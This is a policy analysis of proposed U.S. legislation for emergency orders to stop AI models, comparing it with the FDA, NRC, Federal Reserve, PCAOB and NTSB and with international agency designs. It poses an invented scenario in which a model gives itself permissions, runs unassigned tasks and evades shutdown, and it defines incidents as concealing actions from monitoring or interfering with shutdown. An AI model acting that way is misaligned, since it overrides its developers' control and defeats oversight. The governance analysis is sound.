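Before issuing an order under this bill, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside structured testing. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident also occurs, even without harm, if a model interferes with a shutdown, conceals its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Representative Lieu's office, describes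 orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not require the secretary to show any risk of a catastrophe.

The order must be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the civil penalty in section 8. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill would let officials issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed the order.

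The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. Section 8 overrides any other law on the same subject that does not expressly refer to it, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Homeland Security could argue that its order responded to a past incident rather than an imminent catastrophe, but a developer could contest that in court during an emergency.

### An invented escape

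Suppose Developer C, the invented company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years, has trained a new model using more than $100 million worth of computation. Only the company's staff use it. At 9 a.m. on 1 March, engineers discover that the model has given itself new permissions during ordinary research work. It is running tasks that nobody assigned, on company servers the engineers cannot yet shut down, but it has not harmed anyone.

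The table applies each design as if it were in force. It assumes that C has already hired an IVO if the design requires one, and that C receives any order at 9 a.m. on 5 March.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | C, to the under secretary; C's IVO, to the secretary, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | C; also government examiners, if they see an imminent severe risk that existing rules do not address | C, if the bill covers this model |
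| By when? | C by 9 a.m. on 4 March; the IVO within 72 hours of its finding | C "promptly"; examiners immediately | 16 March |
| Is the legal test met? | Only with evidence of a possible catastrophe | Only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Probably, if the bill covers this model |
| Who may act? | Secretary of commerce | Senior officials named in the law | Secretary of homeland security |
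| How long does the order last? | Until 19 April at most; a final order issued that day would run to 18 July and be renewable | Until 9 a.m. on 8 March, or longer if the government goes to court | No end date |

Under the FRONTIER Act, C must report the loss of control even though nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour deadline would apply only if the escape could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The IVO might learn of the escape much later, because C must answer the IVO's requests for information but no clause requires C to tell the IVO that something has gone wrong.

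The commerce secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but would have to connect the particular model to a possible catastrophe. The case for stopping it would be fairly strong if earlier tests had shown that the model could break into well-defended networks, and it might soon reach the internet. The case would be weak if the model were poor at hacking and confined to a few isolated machines.

C's short incident report might not contain the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. The under secretary could order an extra assessment by an IVO, and the secretary could issue a provisional order in the meantime.

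ARI's officials would need similar evidence, but government examiners who had tested C's internal models might already have it. C might also have to stop without an order, under the halting conditions in its own safety framework.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the easiest test to meet, since the model seems to have pursued a goal that nobody intended, but the bill may not cover C. It applies to a company that operates a large AI system, makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. C has sold nothing based on the escaped model. The government could argue that C qualifies because it sells other models, and that an incident involving any of its large models then counts. C would reply that "such technology" must mean the model that escaped.

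Homeland Security could try to settle this in advance, because the bill requires it to make annual updates to the definitions of the companies and technology covered. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which may explain why it deals poorly with internal models.

### Who would alert the secretary?

Section 8 covers every frontier developer, but only the IVOs would be required to warn the secretary, and only a handful of companies would need an IVO. Suppose the same escape happened at Developer A, the invented company with no revenue and $3 billion in spending. A would have to report it to the under secretary, but no outside expert would have a duty to warn the secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not cover A because A would not meet the act's revenue test.

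Even a prompt report might not lead to action. The under secretary must review it but need not pass it on, and an IVO refers a danger to the secretary only "for consideration". An official who read about C's escape on 4 March and did nothing would not break any rule. Congress could require the under secretary to forward every report of a loss of control within a day, and the secretary to record in writing why an order was or was not necessary. These duties would make reports harder to ignore without giving anyone more power to shut a model down.

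Section 8 has no delayed start, so the secretary could issue orders on the day the bill became law, possibly months before incident reporting or IVO assessments began to provide warnings. ARI warned in July that the private market for verification would take years to set up. It also objected that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The secretary could intervene in such a release only if the danger met the emergency test.

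House members have taken two steps to learn about AI safety incidents, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a model. Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. In November, a cross-party group started an AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of such incidents as they happen, Lau and colleagues reported.

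### Weights that are already public

An emergency order cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published. A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights earlier and runs them independently. The clause on modified versions does not help, because it only extends the order to more models. Even if Congress extended the order to everyone, officials would still have to find every copy.

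The other two designs would also have trouble stopping a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. ARI's officials could recall a model from service, but that works only where the developer or another known company runs it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models offered through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a download may not qualify. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a page from his office, Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps.

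If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the government has to act before the release. But under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might have no warning until that day. Requiring a month's notice before anyone publishes frontier weights would probably prevent more harm than a stronger emergency power.

### The fear of arbitrary shutdowns

Making it easier to stop a model also makes it easier to stop one for a bad reason. Section 8 guards against this better than the unpublished criteria the administration used in 2026. The secretary would have to give reasons, notify congressional committees within three days and publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might never learn that the government had stopped a model for six weeks.

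At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of task that rival models could complete would grow by about a third in 45 days. A company that later proved the order unjustified could not recover that time, and the bill provides no compensation.

Anthropic's draft bill would prevent most such mistakes, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before stopping anything. Baker Botts observed in November that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That record supports keeping emergency orders rare, but it is a weaker argument for making officials wait for a judge, since a model spreading through computer networks could do great damage before the court ruled.

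ARI's order is a better compromise because it stops the model immediately and brings the evidence before a judge within days. Three days is enough only if officials already know the model well, as ARI's examiners would. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department no testers of its own, so after 72 hours its lawyers might have little to show a judge except a short incident report. An agency that knows less about a model needs longer to justify stopping it, but a long order without a judge's approval is the most open to abuse. Congress could shorten the wait by letting a court review a provisional order after a week or two, but the department would then need its own way to examine the model.

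## How does it compare with regulators in other industries?

Most designs for an AI agency borrow from an existing American regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power.

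| Regulator | What it learns first | How deep its access goes | What it may order | Who pays | What expanded its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Animal data and trial plans, before human trials | Trial data, company records, factories | A halt to a trial; refusal or withdrawal of approval | Company fees and taxpayers, about half each | Poisonings, birth defects, Vioxx |
| NRC | Design and accident analysis, before construction | Inspectors based at each plant | Refusal, suspension or loss of a license | Almost entirely license holders | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
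| Federal Reserve | Quarterly financial reports | Standing teams with access to records and staff | Corrections, fines, limits on growth | Its own income | The 2008 financial crisis |
| PCAOB | Registration and annual reports | Auditors' working papers and staff | Fines, bans, loss of registration | Listed companies and brokers | Enron and WorldCom, 2001–2002 |
| NTSB | Notice of an accident | Wreckage, records and testimony, by subpoena if needed | Nothing; it recommends | Taxpayers | Separation from the Transportation Department, 1975 |

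### Drugs: testing and approval

A company must apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the plans for the trials and the results of any earlier human research. Reviewers have 30 days to decide whether the trials may begin. They can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but they rarely do.

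| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Not specified | Not applicable |

At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. The company then needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it can apply to sell the drug.

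The company and FDA staff agree beforehand on the "end points", the measurable results that will show whether the drug works. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of drug and AI specialists, gives the example of a tumor shrinking. This can be measured sooner than remission.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the FDA's standard is usually higher than their own. It also gives them a reason to behave well, since they will need approval for their next drug. AI developers release new products more often than drug companies do, so the same incentive could work on them. AI Now adds that withholding approval is a stronger threat than a fine, which a large technology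 company can treat as a cost of doing business.

Among the current bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to the FDA's system because it would make a model's release depend on a review by the NSA. But the NSA would first see the model when the developer was ready to release it, whereas the FDA follows a drug for years before it goes on sale.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Because a drug is a fixed molecule, the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. An AI developer may update a model every week, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that evidence about one version may therefore not apply to the next, and that regulators would struggle to decide when a modified model needs a new approval.

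Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how often it occurs. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. This works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. The same calculation would be misleading for 3,000 harmless answers from an AI model, because attackers search for the rare request that produces a dangerous answer.

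Phase 3 trials also take too long for AI. At the pace METR estimated, the length of task that models can complete would grow tenfold during a one-year trial.

Finally, a drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it stays unreleased, but an unreleased AI model can still do damage, as in the Hugging Face breach, and thieves can steal it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an AI regulator would need to approve not only releases but also large training runs, as ControlAI proposes. They do not consider the obstacles permanent. Better tests would help, and so would having only a few large developers, whose training runs are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power.

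AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models. A regulator could test whether a program finds tumors in chest scans, but it could not list every use of the model the program is built on. For general-purpose models, AI Now suggests looking at financial regulation instead, and requiring at least clear documentation of the model and its training data.

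The FDA also has help that an AI agency would lack. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, but there is no comparable profession between an AI developer and its users.

### Powers won after disasters

The FDA's powers grew in stages over a century. The first federal drug law, in 1906, covered false labels and adulterated products. It allowed action only against drugs already on the market, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how Clark Stanley paid a $20 fine after federal chemists tested his snake oil in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil.

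In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. But according to an FDA history, a company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that rule. Doctors linked the drug, a German sleeping pill, to the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. In 1962, Congress reversed the rule, barring new drugs from sale until the FDA approved them. According to *Time Line*, a chronology of American drug regulation, companies also had to prove for the first time that their drugs worked, and FDA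 inspectors gained access to more company records.

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. The American AI Security Act would similarly let a developer release its model if the NSA ran out of time. An NSA reviewer with doubts like those Frances Kelsey had about thalidomide at the FDA would also have at most 60 days, and might have no way to restart the review period.

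The next expansion of the FDA's powers covered drugs already on sale. Merck withdrew Vioxx, a popular anti-inflammatory drug, in 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes the debate that followed over the FDA's limited powers after approval. A 2007 law strengthened those powers and authorized $225 million over five years for drug safety, according to the National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012).

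Monitoring after sale remains the weaker part of drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on the market, so an AI agency that relied on promises of later testing would need to penalize companies that broke them.

The FDA's history shows that an agency can start small and gain strong powers, but it is a poor model for planning an AI agency. The FDA took 56 years to go from checking labels to full control over drug approval, and the main steps followed deaths or injuries. This strengthens the case for writing an AI agency's later powers into the first law.

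### The FDA's budget and who supplies it

The FDA has a budget of about $7.0 billion for 2026, with 52% of it coming from company fees. It had the equivalent of 20,306 full-time staff in 2025 and estimated that it would have 18,057 in 2026. Its human drugs program has a budget of $2.5 billion, with 73% coming from fees. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year, which is less than 1% of the human drugs budget.

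Congress introduced fees for prescription drugs in 1992 and reconsiders them every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) explains that the fees are supposed to add to public money, not replace it. Between 2021 and 2026, the fees rose by 32%, while public money rose by 4%.

Industry fees let the FDA hire reviewers without depending entirely on Congress. But AI Now warns that the agency has to account for its spending to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage. An AI agency would be more vulnerable to this leverage because a few developers would pay most of the fees. Congress could reduce it by setting the fees in law and keeping the developers out of decisions about how the agency spends them.

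### The case against an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon softened Hassett's remarks. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argued against the idea.

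Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to this and related drugs, and tens of thousands per decade from FDA delays in general. It attributes the delays to how blame falls, since officials face public anger if they approve a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one.

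The essay argues that delaying an AI model could be worse than delaying a product in another industry, because a general-purpose model might speed up medicine, cybersecurity and much else at the same time. It adds that start-ups and university laboratories might not survive the wait, though large companies could, and that many models become obsolete within 10 to 15 months.

The point about blame is persuasive, and an AI agency would probably face the same pressure. The estimates of deaths are less certain because they depend on assumptions about how quickly doctors would have adopted each drug. They also leave out the harm that the same caution prevented, such as when it kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. Delaying an AI model may also do less harm than delaying a drug, since customers can keep using the previous model while a patient may have no alternative treatment. The reviews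 in the current American bills would take one or two months, not years.

A constitutional objection could be harder to answer. The essay argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring official permission to release one could be a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. AI Now also considers free speech an unresolved problem for requiring approval before release. A rule limited to testing for specific dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, would be easier to defend than a general requirement to prove that a model is safe.

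In July 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called FDA-style approval of AI deeply flawed but argued that the White House's current informal control over releases was worse in some ways. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under rules that Congress wrote. Companies know what evidence it expects and can challenge its decisions.

### Reactors: a license and an inspector on site

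Sam Altman endorsed the comparison with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2023. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, uses the NRC as a reference point for a new five-member agency. The agency could investigate companies, require reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and it might have to report on AI risks within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license developers or take money from them.

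A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It must describe the design and the site, analyze possible accidents and plan for emergencies. The NRC took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That is fast for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but many AI models are in use for less than 18 months.

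ControlAI's proposed training license resembles a construction permit for a nuclear reactor, since a developer would need permission before a dangerous model existed. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can judge a reactor from its design because engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how it will behave. A description of a model's training does not let developers calculate what the model will be able to do.

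The NRC's resident inspectors are a better example to copy. The commission began basing inspectors at some plants in 1978 and extended the program after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Each plant normally has at least two. NRC rules give them the same immediate access as a regular plant employee, subject to security and safety checks. The commission limits how long inspectors can stay at one site to keep them from growing too close to the operator.

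Dario Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, is almost the same arrangement. A dozen inspectors could cover six developers, with two at each company. They could not follow thousands of AI agents, but they would be on site and could ask why the safety team had objected to a launch.

On-site inspectors can catch staff misconduct that testing the machines would miss. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. An AI inspector might similarly find that engineers assigned to review AI agents' work were approving it without reading it.

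Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and it had suspected cracks and considered ordering an early shutdown. It had the access and authority to act, but it gave too much weight to the owner's assurances and let the reactor run for several more weeks.

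### Independence from the White House

Congress made the NRC independent to make it hard for presidents to interfere with its decisions, but that protection has weakened. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the ruling means every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Sunstein thinks there may be other exceptions, but that Congress probably could not create an independent AI commission. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to remove the commission's members without good cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

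The ruling weakens one argument for a separate agency. ControlAI's commission would have staggered terms and members from both parties, but those rules offer little protection if the president can dismiss anyone who disagrees with him. Published standards, written reasons and court appeals then matter more, because they limit what an agency can do even when its leaders want to please the president.

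### Banks: examiners who stay all year

The Federal Reserve assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal records, question managers and compare how different banks handle the same risk. ARI copied this arrangement for its proposed government examiners.

Bank examiners have much better information than AI examiners would. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators track hundreds if not thousands of indicators at each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, is also a widely accepted measure of a bank's safety. An examiner can tell a bank to raise its capital ratio from 9% to 10%, but there is no comparable number for the safety of an AI model.

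When examiners find a problem, they usually begin with a confidential demand that the bank fix it. If the bank does not, the Fed can issue a formal order, impose fines or remove managers. It can also stop a bank from growing. In 2018, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from increasing its total assets until it improved its management, after scandals that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. The limit lasted until 2025.

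An AI agency could issue a similar order capping the computing power a developer uses for training until it fixes its monitoring. The developer could keep selling its existing models, so the order would do less damage than a shutdown. It would also be easier to justify than an emergency order, because the agency would only have to prove that the monitoring was poor.

The Fed pays for bank supervision out of its own income, which comes mostly from interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress cannot weaken supervision by cutting the Fed's budget. An AI agency would have no such income and would have to rely on Congress or on fees.

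Close supervision has not prevented bank failures. Carpenter and Ezell recall that before 2008 regulators ran stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis, but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make an AI model misbehave, has the same weakness because testers mostly try attacks that somebody has already thought of. After the crisis, Congress required regular, tougher stress tests and closer supervision of the largest banks, but it loosened the rules for some of them in 2018.

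Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The Fed's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had recognized many of the weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. Some staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

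An AI agency could fail in the same way. ARI's examiners might find every important fault at a developer and still achieve nothing if their superiors kept asking for more proof. A deadline after each warning would help. If the company had not fixed the fault by then, the agency would have to impose a penalty or explain in writing why it was not imposing one.

### Auditors: checking the checkers

American accountants largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed after hiding their true finances. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It is a private nonprofit that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and listed companies pay most of its costs. A firm must register with the board to audit a listed company.

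The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits to review, read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. In 2023, they found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors seek out risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure is still striking for an old profession with detailed standards, and private AI verifiers would start without that experience or those standards.

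The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. An AI agency could do the same with a developer's weak security, which would give the developer a reason to fix it without telling attackers where to look in the meantime.

ARI would have its regulator inspect IVOs as the PCAOB inspects auditors. The comparison is good because both systems depend on private firms that have a commercial reason to please the companies they check. ARI would go further than the PCAOB system, in which listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. It would pay IVOs through a public fund and have the government assign some of them.

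The PCAOB's experience also shows how an inspector's secrets can leak. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, through former board employees it had hired and a contact still working there. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and cheating by its staff on training exams. An AI developer that learned the agency's secret test questions could similarly prepare its models for them. ARI's limits on staff moving between examiners and developers are meant to prevent such leaks.

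The PCAOB also offers a useful precedent for gaining access to foreign companies. For years, China did not let the board fully inspect auditors there. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove the affected Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the board gained the access it wanted. The threat worked because the companies needed American investors. A similar threat would have less effect on a Chinese developer that gives its model weights away.

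Unlike accounting, AI safety still has no written standard to audit against. Gadinis, a law professor, argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks, internal reviews and outside testers, but no independent auditor checks each company's work against a common set of requirements. He would create an independent board to write the standard and a corps of auditors to apply it, instead of a new federal agency.

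His model is the body that writes international accounting standards. Professional associations founded it in 1973 and controlled it for decades. The SEC refused to accept its standards unless it changed, and in 2001 it became independent of the industry, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

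This would protect the standards from political pressure better than an agency could, but it took 28 years to become independent, and did so only after a government regulator insisted. A board for AI would also need the government's support to make developers comply. The PCAOB is also exposed to politics, because the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, although the final law left that out.

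### Accidents: investigation without regulation

The NTSB had about 400 staff and a budget of around $140 million in 2024. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can inspect wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify, but it cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft. It publishes its account of the cause and recommends changes. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

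The National Transportation Safety Board was originally part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei has cited as a model for AI, certifies aircraft, so it should not be the only body that explains why one crashed. UK AISI faced the same problem in July 2026, when agents in its tests acted against real people and the institute itself wrote the public report on what had gone wrong.

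Manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB gather facts because they know their equipment best, but the board's staff write the analysis without them. Parties to a lawsuit generally cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence, which makes companies more willing to cooperate.

Since 1976, NASA has run a separate system that collects reports of near misses, and it removes names before sharing the findings. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for AI developers or their staff.

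An AI investigator could copy most of this. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports but would not give officials the power to investigate them, so a body with subpoena powers would fill a gap. It would also need something like the flight recorders that airliners must carry, in the form of a law requiring developers to keep complete records of what their agents did. Otherwise, the evidence could disappear before an investigator arrived.

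The NTSB's weakness is that others can ignore its recommendations. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended automatic systems to stop such crashes. Congress required them in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020. NTSB investigations also often take a year or more, and an AI developer may have replaced a model by then. An AI investigator should therefore publish urgent findings within weeks, and a separate regulator would need the authority to enforce its recommendations.

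The federal government has already tried a version of the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the following year with members from government and private companies. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and needed to overhaul its security culture.

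The Cyber Safety Review Board was not established by statute and could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members by memo while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. Congress would have had to pass a law to abolish the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

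One of the House bills on AI and cyberthreats would create a similar investigative board in the same department, this time by statute, which would make it harder to abolish. The board would still need subpoena power and a reliable budget. CAISI has the same weakness as the dissolved board because Congress has not yet established it in law.

### What transfers to AI

| Regulator | AI proposal that borrows from it | What transfers | What does not |
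|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | American AI Security Act's review before release | Early notice of trials; a veto that rewards careful testing | Agreed end points; a product that stays the same; trials lasting years |
| NRC | Sunstein's commission; Amodei's evaluators inside companies | Inspectors on site with an employee's access | Judging safety from a design; licenses that last for decades |
| Federal Reserve | ARI's standing examiners | Year-round examination; limits on growth until a company fixes a fault | A capital ratio; a large existing workforce; income of its own |
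| PCAOB | ARI's oversight of IVOs; Gadinis's auditors | Inspection of private verifiers; secrecy that ends if a fault remains | A mature written standard to audit against |
| NTSB | House proposal for a cyber incident board | Subpoenas; independence from the regulator; protection for those who report near misses | Investigations lasting a year or more; evidence that survives without a duty to keep logs |
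| Cyber Safety Review Board | The same House proposal | Frank public reports on digital incidents | Reliance on voluntary cooperation and an executive order |

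## What could an international agency see and do?

A national agency can keep a foreign model off its country's market, but it cannot inspect the company that made the model or stop people abroad from using it. Even if Congress gave an American agency every power in the 2026 proposals, it would have no authority over a training run in China.

A national agency also cannot assure rivals that its own country is keeping a promise. If American officials announced that every American developer had stopped training larger models, China would have only their word for it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites Hans Blix, who once headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. Blix pointed out that an elevator certificate would be less convincing if the building's owner had done the inspection.

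Each government therefore has a reason to keep its rules loose in case the others are doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

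### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose the mildest design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether each country regulates its AI companies properly and leave the companies themselves to national regulators. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency sets standards for licensing aviation staff, and national authorities issue the licenses. The IAIO plan leaves out military and intelligence systems because private companies build most of the leading models and arms control would take longer to negotiate.

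The IAIO would first check whether a country had adopted the international standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal gives three licenses as an example of such standards. A developer would need one license for the company itself and another for any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the operator of any data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. Companies would send details of a planned model to their own government. The IAIO could inspect a company only if that government asked it to, which might suit a small country that could not afford its own regulator. The IAIO might also track who owns AI chips and where they are.

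As a sanction, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them AI chips. In the stricter version of the plan, a country would have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. If Brazil lost its certificate, for example, Japan might prefer to keep buying Brazilian software and let other countries bear the cost of punishing Brazil, but it would risk losing its own certificate. By the plan's own account, the stricter version could break down if a very large market left.

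*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, leaves the organization's voting rules open. The options include permanent seats, decisions by consensus and votes weighted by the size of each country's economy. Some board seats could go to whichever countries had the most advanced AI industries at the time, just as some IAEA board seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The paper suggests that a few major players could found the organization and that trade bans could then draw in other countries.

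Leaving inspection to national regulators helps protect commercial secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 10<sup>23</sup> and fall below the licensing threshold. The IAIO would need to know about the improvement, but if its international staff learned the method, they might pass it to competitors or rival governments. Under this plan, the American regulator could report the gain in efficiency without revealing the method.

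The drawback is that countries with leading developers would go on inspecting those developers themselves. China would learn whether American law looked adequate, but not whether a particular company obeyed it. The trade bans would also be hardest to use against the countries that matter most. The United States has no federal license for AI developers, so it would fail certification today under the example standards, but Europe and Japan seem unlikely to respond by banning every product made with American AI.

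### An agency that grows in stages

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA) that would eventually check companies and data centers directly. The paper also proposes national regulation, an agreement on chip exports, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models.

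The IAIA would have two mandates, like the IAEA. It would spread the benefits of AI, for example by helping poorer countries acquire skills and computing capacity, and it would try to prevent unsafe or insecure development. The first mandate would give countries without a leading developer a reason to join. The agency would grow out of cooperation between existing offices:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models and share the results.
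2. The institutes build secure ways to exchange data and agree on how to run their tests.
3. Governments turn these methods into common safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries and companies follow the safeguards.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centers.

Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Later, the agency could check chips remotely. In one proposed method, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to chips picked at random. A chip used for an undeclared training run may not solve the puzzle in time. The test doesn't show the auditor what the chip was computing.

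The delay before a chip responds to an auditor can also help show where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 7 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the auditor. If someone smuggled a chip from Europe to China, its responses to a European auditor would arrive too late.

The sanction would come from the agreement on chip exports, whose members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the IAIA had not found compliant. The threat is serious because the main suppliers are in only five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. It would be less effective against a country that learned to make its own advanced chips.

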